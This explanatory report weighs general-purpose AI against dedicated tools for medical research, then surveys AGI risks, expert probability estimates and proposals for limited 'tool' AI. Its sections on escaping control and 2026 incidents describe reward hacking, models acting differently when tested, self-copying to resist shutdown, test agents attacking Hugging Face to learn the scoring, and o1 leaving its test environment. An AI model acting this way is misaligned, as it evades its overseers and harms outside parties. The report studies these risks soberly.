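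Some evidence supports Anthropic's account. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) reports that, according to the session records, Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the unusual repeats. It also reports signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. So Claude could have spotted the pattern without having read about it, although this doesn't prove that it had no earlier knowledge of the enzymes.

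The patent could be another source. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so the enzymes, though perhaps not the repeats, may have been public long before the search. Anthropic could repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre's group identified the repeats. If that model found them, it would mostly resolve his concern about training, but a failure might only mean that the older model is less capable.

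The result was less new to specialists than the announcement implied. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco who had discussed the enzymes with Mestre for years, says many people in the field knew about them. If Claude found them independently, its speed is still impressive, because it did a large part of an expert's work in under a day. Nobody knows yet whether the system has any medical use.

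Mestre is moving his projects off Claude, and the dispute may also make other scientists hesitate to give unpublished results to a general model. That would deprive AI of data needed for this kind of research.

### Text, images and molecules

The discovery claims don't compare general models with specialised ones. Researchers began doing that with medical exam questions, and general models did surprisingly well.

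In 2023 Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft published *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* They tested GPT-4, which had no special medical training, on questions like those in the US medical licensing exam. Their software found similar solved questions to use as examples, had GPT-4 reason step by step, and shuffled the answer options several times before taking a majority vote. GPT-4 scored 90.2%, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, a Google model tuned for medicine. Without these techniques GPT-4 scored about 82%, which is lower than Med-PaLM 2.

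Jeong, Garg and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024). They compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built from, and chose the best prompts for each model separately. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical version won in 12.1% of comparisons, lost in 38.2% and tied in the rest. A likely reason is that the general models had already been trained on so much medical text that more added little.

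In December 2025, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* reported a similar result for products that doctors use. Vishwanath and colleagues gave 1,000 test items to two clinical assistants, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general models did better, and GPT-5 did best. However, some of the items came from HealthBench, which was made by GPT-5's developer, OpenAI, and good answers to test questions don't guarantee better care.

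General models have done much worse with medical images. *Is ChatGPT-5 Ready for Mammogram VQA?* (Li et al., 2025) found that GPT-5 caught 63.5% of cancers and correctly cleared only 52.3% of women without cancer. Those rates add up to 116%, and random guessing would give about 100%. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with dedicated AI reached 80.5% and 98.5%, which add up to 179%. The two studies used different images from different women, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but Li et al. also found that GPT-5 lagged behind specialised models. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer general models may have narrowed the gap.

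A language model can learn to predict how molecules behave, but this also takes specialised training. Google trained TxGemma, a version of its Gemma language model, on data from drug development. Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues tested it on 66 tasks, such as predicting whether a compound is toxic (*TxGemma*, 2025). It did at least as well as the best specialised model on 50 of them, and better on 26. This suggests that one model can replace many narrow predictors if the data to train it exist.

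### A planner that calls on specialists

A general model can run a program that predicts molecular behaviour instead of having to predict it itself. The clearest example is the Virtual Lab, which Swanson, Wu and colleagues at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (*Nature*, 2025). The researchers wanted nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would attach to recent variants of the coronavirus.

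The researchers used GPT-4o to play a principal investigator, who recruited an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine learning specialist. It also played a critic, who looked for mistakes. The characters met in text and made the project's main decisions. They chose to work with nanobodies rather than full antibodies, and to modify four existing ones rather than invent new ones. Then they chose three specialised programs and wrote code to connect them.

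1. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, suggested mutations that were likely to give a workable protein.
2. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold for several proteins at once, predicted how each mutated nanobody would fit against the virus's spike protein.
3. Rosetta, which estimates energies from the physics of molecules, calculated how tightly the two would bind.

The pipeline combined the results into one score, kept the best candidates and mutated them again. After four rounds it had 92 designs. The human researchers wrote about 1% of the words in the discussions.

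Researchers made the 92 nanobodies in the laboratory, and more than 90% of the designs produced soluble protein. Two bound better to a recent variant and still attached to the original virus. That low proportion is not unusual, because drug designers expect most of their designs to fail. The tests measured binding, so it's still unknown whether either nanobody would protect an animal or a person.

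GPT-4o planned the work and wrote the code, while the specialised programs predicted how the proteins would behave. A skilled computational biologist could have done GPT-4o's part, but without the specialised programs there would have been no reliable way to choose between designs.

Newer systems use the same arrangement. NVIDIA, which sells AI chips, now also offers a toolkit of programs that agents can call for tasks such as protein folding and molecular docking. Anthropic and OpenAI are connecting to it, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic, NVIDIA Move AI Agents Deeper into Scientific Workflows* (2026).

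Biomni, a research agent from Stanford, shows how much the tools can add. *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports that it correctly diagnosed about 85% of patients from their full genomes, compared with 5% for Claude 4 Sonnet alone. The tools helped less on a set of very hard exam questions, where Biomni scored 17.3%, compared with 12.2% for Claude with access to research and 6% for Claude alone.

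The strongest result of this kind in 2026 is in protein design. Anthropic asked two Claude models to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target. The models succeeded on 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Two outside firms made and tested the proteins. One, Adaptyv Bio, says the models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks, though it worked with Anthropic on the project and has an interest in promoting its laboratory.

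The count of targets is less informative than it looks. Anthropic says that 10–15% of designs typically work in this field, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. If 10% work and a team tests 30 designs for a target, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The strength of the binding is more impressive. By Anthropic's account, some of Claude's best designs bound several times more tightly than any published before. Human experts used to need months per target for such work. But Claude ran inside a workbench that connects it to scientific databases and software, so the success is due to both the model and these tools.

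### Help at the laboratory bench

Written tests suggest that general models know how to do laboratory experiments, although someone still has to carry them out. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude scored 0.83 on questions about laboratory protocols, compared with 0.79 for people (Buntz, 2025, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*).

The results of a randomised trial are less encouraging. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They gave 77 access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model the steps of making a virus. They had to work out their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers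 mainly wanted to know whether AI could help novices misuse biology, but ordinary medical research uses the same skills.

The core sequence was to keep human cells alive, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Four people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to making success more than two and a half times as likely.

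The trial was inconclusive because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. In DNA assembly, the models often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

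The trial used models from mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The results don't show how much newer models, which are much more capable, would help. They also don't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have basic lab skills and are better at spotting wrong answers. They do show that a good score on a written test can greatly overstate how much a model helps someone in the lab.

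### What a mixed system means for the choice

If general models work best with specialised tools, the earlier cost comparison needs changing. In that example, twenty dedicated tools cost $100 billion, while medical users paid $25 billion as their share of a general system. If the general system still needs the tools, the medical bill is

25 + 100 = $125 billion

The extra $25 billion pays for a planner that reads the literature, chooses experiments and writes code. To provide the same value per dollar, the planner would have to make the tools at least 25% more productive or save an equivalent amount in researchers' time. That seems achievable if skilled people are scarce, but it is a much smaller claim than saying that one general system would replace a thousand tools.

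The experiments so far don't measure how much a general model adds as a planner. Biomni's results show what happens when such a model gets specialised tools. To measure its contribution, researchers would also have to give human teams the same tools and laboratory budget, some with a general model and some without, and count the useful candidates each team found. The comparison should continue past cell cultures, because an AI that produces more ideas may only produce more failures later.

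The mixed systems also make it harder to say which route deserves the credit, since their successes could be counted for either. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) lists the choice of rentosertib's target as an example of an AI-generated hypothesis, alongside teams of agents that play the roles of PhD students and postdocs. C2S-Scale and TxGemma began as general language models and became specialized through training.

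Supporters of the general route can reasonably point out that the planners were possible only because companies built broad models, and that the planners should improve as those models do. Gottweis and colleagues expect Co-Scientist to benefit from newer versions of Gemini. But all of these results came from existing models, and the people who ran the experiments chose the goals, supplied the specialised tools and did most or all of the laboratory work.

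## What harm could general AI do before any cure arrives?

A drug designed by AGI would still need years of trials, as drugs proposed by today's general models do. Many of the dangers people fear from AGI involve no such wait. A company could lose control of a system while training or testing it, and a criminal could misuse it on the day of its release. Critics of the general route conclude that everyone would bear the risks of AGI for years before anyone got the cures. Amodei, who is building such systems, worries about the same mismatch and doesn't want "the benefits of AI to be slowed while its risks loom large".

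### A timeline with AGI in year 0

In the earlier pipeline example, AGI completed discovery and animal work in half a year, and trials and review took another seven years. On that timeline, if AGI arrives in year 0, regulators approve the first AGI-designed drugs in year 7.5. The table gives the earliest time each benefit or harm could plausibly start, not a forecast that it will.

| Year | Benefits | Harms |
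|---|---|---|
| Before 0 (training and testing) | Few | Developers lose control of a system, or thieves steal it |
| 0 (release) | Diagnosis, medical advice, new uses for approved drugs | Cyberattacks, fraud, help for weapon makers |
| 0.5 | Volunteers in trials receive the first AGI-designed drugs | Job losses, automated surveillance |
| 1–7 | More drugs enter trials | Seizures of power, gradual loss of control |
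| 7.5 | Regulators approve the first AGI-designed drugs | Earlier dangers continue |

At today's rate of more than 60 million deaths a year, over 450 million people would die during those seven and a half years. They would face the danger from AGI but get none of the drugs it designed, unless they joined a trial.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI brings a 1% chance of catastrophe every year. Over the 7.5 years before the first approval, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^7.5, or about 7%. If reforms cut trials and review to three years, the wait falls to 3.5 years and the chance to about 3.5%. The reforms wouldn't make AGI safer, but people would be more likely to get some cures before a catastrophe.

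William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate a related problem in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by imagining the past century's technological and political change compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and people would have had a tenth of the time to make the same decisions. Faster research brings new dangers sooner without helping legislatures act any faster.

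Because cures would take a long time to arrive, society would take on the risk of AGI before seeing any of them, and a catastrophe in year 3 would cancel all the cures due afterwards. Slowing AGI would still harm patients, since it would delay every drug that AGI designs.

### Early benefits and late dangers

AGI would help some patients immediately. It could diagnose illnesses, answer medical questions and find new uses for approved drugs. Amodei also hopes that faster biomedical progress will strengthen defences against biological attack. But general models already do well on medical questions, and dedicated AI already helps read mammograms, so only some of this benefit depends on AGI.

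Some of the danger may also come late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts surveyed in May and June 2026 considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They estimated the chance that AI in this scenario directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The median estimates were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

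If AGI arrived in 2030, its first drugs would reach patients around the middle of 2037. If the risk between 2030 and 2050 is spread evenly, the cumulative risk by then is roughly 2.5%, a quarter of the total for the century. So on these forecasts most of the risk comes after the first cures, which weakens the argument from timing. The argument is much stronger for someone who expects a similar total risk within ten years, as several prominent researchers do.

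If slow experiments delay cures, they should also delay some harms. An AI system that set out to seize power might need factories, robots or human helpers, and it couldn't arrange all of those without trial and error. But much of the wait for a drug is spent checking that it works and is safe, and someone who steals data or makes a weapon doesn't have to run those checks.

### How AI could escape control

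Shah and colleagues divide the dangers of AGI into four kinds. Misuse means that a user tells the system to do harm. Misalignment means that the system knowingly does harm its developer didn't intend. Mistakes are harms that the system doesn't foresee, and structural risks arise when many people, companies and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. Shah and colleagues think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary testing already works well against mistakes.

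In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in roughly four steps how misalignment could end in disaster.

1. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they really want. The system may find an unintended way to get the reward, or learn some other aim that produces the same behaviour during training.
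2. Tests fail to reveal the problem. The most advanced systems can often tell that someone is testing them, and they sometimes behave differently when they can.
3. The system acquires resources and power and avoids being switched off, because these things help with almost any aim.
4. People can't stop it. It might copy itself to other computers, break into critical systems or persuade people to leave it running.

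Human extinction could be a side effect of an AI pursuing some other aim. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared people to ants whose nest lies in the way of a hydroelectric project. The engineer in charge doesn't hate ants but floods the nest anyway. The argument doesn't require the AI to be conscious either, only to pursue its aim effectively.

Each of the four steps is disputed, and modest disagreements about the steps produce large ones about the result. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets about 6% (0.5⁴) for all four. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance gets about 41%.

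Misuse occurs when a person uses AI to do harm. Knowledge of how viruses or toxins affect the body can be used to heal or to harm. Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyberattacks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. A weapon that killed a tenth of humanity would be an unprecedented disaster, but it would not cause extinction. Very few groups want to kill everyone, and one that did would have to reach isolated communities and defeat every attempt at quarantine.

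Competition makes both dangers worse. Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so a race leaves less time for safety research and favours whoever skips it. The least cautious developer may then decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In practice they would share tests and make some of the same mistakes, which would lower this figure, but more developers would still mean more risk.

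Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are in such a race yet, since China hasn't been acting in public as if it is. They fear that American talk of a race could start one.

### What probability do experts give?

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that regularly surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one survey question asks how likely AI progress is to lead to human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in Hungarian, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the December 2024 survey. The means are higher because a minority of researchers give very high estimates.

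Other experts have answered different questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists estimated the chance of "catastrophic harm" within five years, which could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives their figures for individual risks. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports an estimate that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave the BBC in September 2026.

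| Who | What would have to happen | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| 272 specialists | Dangerous AI capabilities cause, for example, over a million deaths or a $100 billion loss | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |
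| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| AI Impacts survey, median researcher | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | 10% "not unreasonable" |

These numbers can't be compared without first looking at the middle columns. A $100 billion loss is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so the 21.5% has little to do with extinction. The groups disagree even when their thresholds are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that if AI caused a major harm event by 2050, there was a one in four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the probability they gave for such an event by 2050 gives about a 16% chance of AI harm of any kind by 2031. The 272 specialists gave a higher probability to a single kind of harm by 2030.

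The gap between 2% and 10% is the most relevant one here. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, so the eight-percentage-point difference roughly indicates how much danger these experts attach to building something like AGI soon. The estimate is rough because slow progress until 2030 could still lead to AGI later in the century.

Individual views vary more widely than the medians. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of its question in 2024, about half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%, according to Portfolio. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models the survey's question. Their agreement with the median researcher adds little evidence, because the models learned from human writing. Amodei has put the chance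 of AI going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole at between 10% and 25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The head of one of Anthropic's safety teams puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

### Why sceptics reject the numbers

Hinton himself says of the risk that "nobody knows how to estimate it". No past event resembles the creation of a superintelligence, so there is no past frequency from which to calculate a probability. People who are good at building AI systems also aren't necessarily good at forecasting how those systems will affect society.

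The surveys are also open to bias, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the selection of respondents and the wording of questions as known sources. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. The two questions sound almost the same, so the 56-year gap is a good reason not to rely on a median of 10%. Wording had a smaller effect on estimates of catastrophe. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

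Who responds can matter even more. At a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median answer before the talks was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate concern. But Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies, some of whom are very worried, were probably underrepresented. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

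Some sceptics object to the scenario rather than the survey. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is, by hypothesis, inconceivable. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were harmful even when people couldn't conceive of them. Others doubt that AI will improve itself as fast as the scenario requires. AI systems can already propose and test changes to their own code, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that this doesn't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect smaller disasters to prompt protective laws long before a tenth of humanity dies.

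These objections are good reasons to distrust any precise estimate of the risk, but they don't support an estimate near zero. Someone who says that experts can't estimate the risk can't also be confident that it is tiny.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's researchers didn't know it was happening, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

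This incident is close to the first step of the misalignment argument. OpenAI rewarded success in a test, and the agents pursued it by attacking a real company, which nobody intended. The incident also supports the claim that harm can begin before release. But the agents' aim was narrow, they were already in a hacking exercise, and OpenAI contained them once it found out. There is no sign that they sought lasting power, and the attack didn't kill anyone. The incident makes loss of control more believable, but it is weak evidence about whether a more capable system could wipe out humanity.

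In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Well-resourced groups already employ specialists, so the model would add to an existing danger. The evidence that AI helps amateurs is weaker, since the trial by Hong and colleagues couldn't show whether older models helped novices in the laboratory. None of this shows a route to extinction, though a company that profits from a model has little reason to exaggerate the danger of releasing it.

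OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after these and similar incidents. Axios reported that OpenAI had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. Anthropic said the same month that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, after its agents had probed US government websites, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

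The pauses give some support to people who expect warnings to lead to action, because two companies in fierce competition stopped valuable work without a law forcing them to. But they chose when to stop and for how long, and the August pause didn't prevent the need for another in September. That month, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

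Opinion among researchers may be shifting too. In December 2024, 34% of those surveyed preferred faster AI progress over the next five years and 34% preferred slower progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The surveys used different questions, so they can't show how far opinion has moved.

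### Young workers

AI could do a lot of damage without killing anyone. Amodei thinks it may put people out of work for longer than earlier technologies did, because it is improving quickly and can replace many human mental abilities at once. He fears an economy stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", in which output soars but many people can't do any work that others will pay for.

The evidence so far is much less dramatic. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This isn't an unemployment rate, since people who can't get one kind of job often take another. If AI is the cause, companies may be using it for the simple tasks they used to give beginners, which would leave them with fewer experienced workers later.

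AI may not explain the whole gap. The same study's title includes the phrase "No Widespread Displacement". Software is one of the fields most exposed to AI, but software companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, so the two causes are hard to separate. Nobody randomly assigned AI to some employers and not others. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of chatbot use with employment records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours, but their data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own.

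An effect on young workers is therefore plausible but unproven, and any such effect came from systems that fall short of AGI. A machine that did most cognitive work as well as capable people would put far more jobs at risk, possibly within months of its release.

### Power and surveillance

A government or company could also use AGI to take or keep power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. Amodei worries about an automated drone army that would obey unlawful orders, and about AI that could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from the data people leave behind. He doesn't trust companies with this power either, including his own.

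Making AI do what its makers intend doesn't remove this danger and could make it worse, because a dictator would want a perfectly obedient system. Some of the danger could come early, because the data a surveillance system would need already exists, and the US government can buy much of it from private companies.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Only two of them, China and Russia, are authoritarian now. The median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them if AI progress is rapid. The same panel gives a much lower chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. In the example that starts in 2030, the first AGI-designed drugs come less than three years before 2040.

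### How disruption could hold up medicine

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the same experts expect large health benefits from rapid progress, including a ten-year increase in life expectancy. But those benefits depend on hospitals, regulators and clinical trials continuing to work during the upheaval. If a cyberattack or political crisis stopped trials for a year, the drugs being tested would be delayed by a year, including those developed without AI.

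Trials also need volunteers who trust the people running them. In a risk assessment that NDTV Profit describes, experts rated healthcare's exposure to AI as moderate in most respects but extreme for false information and loss of privacy. Both routes to cures need patients' records, which patients may refuse to share if they fear that a company or government will misuse them.

Job losses would affect who gets treated. Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, so workers replaced by AI could lose access to medicine just as it improves. Rapid economic growth might pay for universal care, and Amodei suggests taxing AI companies to support people who lose their jobs. But a government would have to act quickly and against opposition from those who gained most.

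Accidents could also lead governments to restrict the AI that medical researchers use. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a decision might well be right, but it would also stop medical uses of the system unless the government exempted them. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended access by any foreign national to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Foreign scientists whose research relied on either model would have had to find another.

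## Can the medical benefits be had without building AGI?

Some people respond to these dangers by proposing to keep medical AI but not build AGI. They disagree about which property makes AGI dangerous, so their plans would leave medical researchers with very different tools.

### Where the line would go

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, would allow the least. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs. He said he might make one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, without internet text, and not to the point where it starts to talk or plan. He would drop even this exception if it complicated the ban.

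Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, where Javorsky also works, would allow much more. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the worst danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre would forbid systems that match or exceed top human experts on all three. AlphaGo was highly intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. An "oracle" that only answers questions could be both highly intelligent and general. Aguirre counts such systems as Tool AI if people can reliably control them. He compares them to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but controllable, rather than to a pet tiger.

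He would enforce this partly through strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if nobody can show they were careless. Developers could avoid it by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of neural networks, wants to remove the AI's goals instead. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose that three theories of a disease have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that they give a certain drug a 10%, 40% and 60% chance of working. The system would answer

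0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 29%

Researchers could also use the disagreement between the theories to choose their next experiment. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea, which is still a research programme and not yet a working substitute for today's models.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes dividing the work among many AI services that each do a bounded task, including services that develop new services. He argues that this could provide everything people want from AGI without an all-purpose agent. But it would not keep AI's capabilities modest. His slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, include the line "Automated service development is general intelligence". His plan therefore does more to address fears of a single powerful agent than fears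 of powerful capabilities in general. Drexler warns that such services could empower bad actors or help somebody build a dangerous agent. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he thought the model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out unlike anything he had expected.

The table shows how three kinds of medical AI would fare under these proposals.

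| Proposal | AlphaFold | General model that suggests experiments | General agent that runs research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's exception | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Aguirre's Tool AI | Fits | Fits, if people stay in control | Fits only if weak or reliably controllable |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | Fits | Fits, if it has no goals of its own | Doesn't fit |
| Drexler's services | Fits | Fits | Fits for bounded tasks |

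Yudkowsky's exception would set medicine back the most, because Co-Scientist and Robin depend on models trained on general text. So do TxGemma and C2S-Scale, even though those two do specialised jobs.

A treaty has to turn such ideas into rules that inspectors can check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. The body running the agreement could make exceptions, including for medical technology. AlphaFold wouldn't need one, because by Aguirre's figures its training took about 2 × 10²⁰ calculations, one five-thousandth of the limit. But two of the largest biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, took roughly 1 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴. Without a medical exception, the ban would already rule out models of that size.

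### Why a tool may not stay a tool

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen says he thinks people will turn tools into agents because agents work better. He describes a cautious arrangement in which an AI sorts chemical structures into likely and unlikely drugs, and doctors decide what to test. He expects competitors to abandon such arrangements. For example, if a person who checks a trading program takes up half the time of each decision, removing that person doubles the program's speed, a gain no firm can ignore.

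In medicine, companies have less reason to remove human review. If researchers spend one day reviewing the AI's choices in each of 50 rounds of laboratory work, those 50 days make up 1.4% of the 9.5 years estimated earlier for a drug on the dedicated route. The pressure to remove review would be much stronger in a robotic laboratory that could finish each round in an hour, because the day of review would then take up nearly all the time.

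Gwern also argues that agency makes AI more intelligent, because an agent can choose which measurement to make next and so learn more from the same number of experiments. It can also just answer questions when acting doesn't help, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. This is a good argument against banning all agency from research. But a program that picks the next 100 compounds for a robot to test needs very little breadth, and Aguirre's rules would allow it.

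Broad models are the difficult case. Aguirre accepts that pushing one of his three properties very hard tends to raise the others, and that a very capable general model may be easy to make autonomous. Someone could turn even Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best serve a goal and having another program carry out the answers. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a planning tool may itself recommend this arrangement, because the best plan makes good use of every resource its owner has, including the AI. A doctor who asked for the best way to cure a disease might get a plan that puts the AI in charge.

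Customers want agents too. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that companies are building agents because agents make business sense, and that training AI to be more effective also makes it behave more like an agent. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which left its test environment to repair broken tests. Medical research is part of this market, as Anthropic's enzyme search with about 950 agents shows.

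Keeping a person in charge doesn't guarantee much if that person stops paying attention. Gwern gives the example of drivers who follow GPS directions without thinking. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in medicine, among Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused the drop, but the result is a reason to test the doctor and the AI together, as the Swedish screening trial did.

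### Knowledge, and proof of narrowness

Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* reports that some AI developers are racing to build self-improving AI because they assume that problems as hard as cancer need superintelligence, not just dedicated tools. Javorsky, by contrast, told the Center for Humane Technology that current progress comes from "scientists building bespoke models off of highly curated data sets", not from ChatGPT.

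She is right about mammograms and about models that predict whether a compound will be toxic. But breadth does seem to help with medical reasoning, since general models have done better than medically adapted ones on exam questions. General models can also already plan a project that uses specialised tools, as the Virtual Lab did when it designed nanobodies.

But an AI system can have broad knowledge and still be limited to a few kinds of action. Drexler's example is a translation program, which works better if it knows a lot about the world but still only translates. Aguirre suggests using perhaps half of a fixed computing budget for general training and the other half for a narrower set of tasks. The result might be superhuman in its speciality and close to human level elsewhere. A medical system of this kind could know most of biology and still have no way to order materials or run code.

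Regulators would have to check that a medical AI really was limited to medicine. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a model may fail a test only because the tester asked the wrong way. This hardly matters for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures from sequences. It matters a great deal for a large language model that a company calls "medical", because the company could sell the same model to banks.

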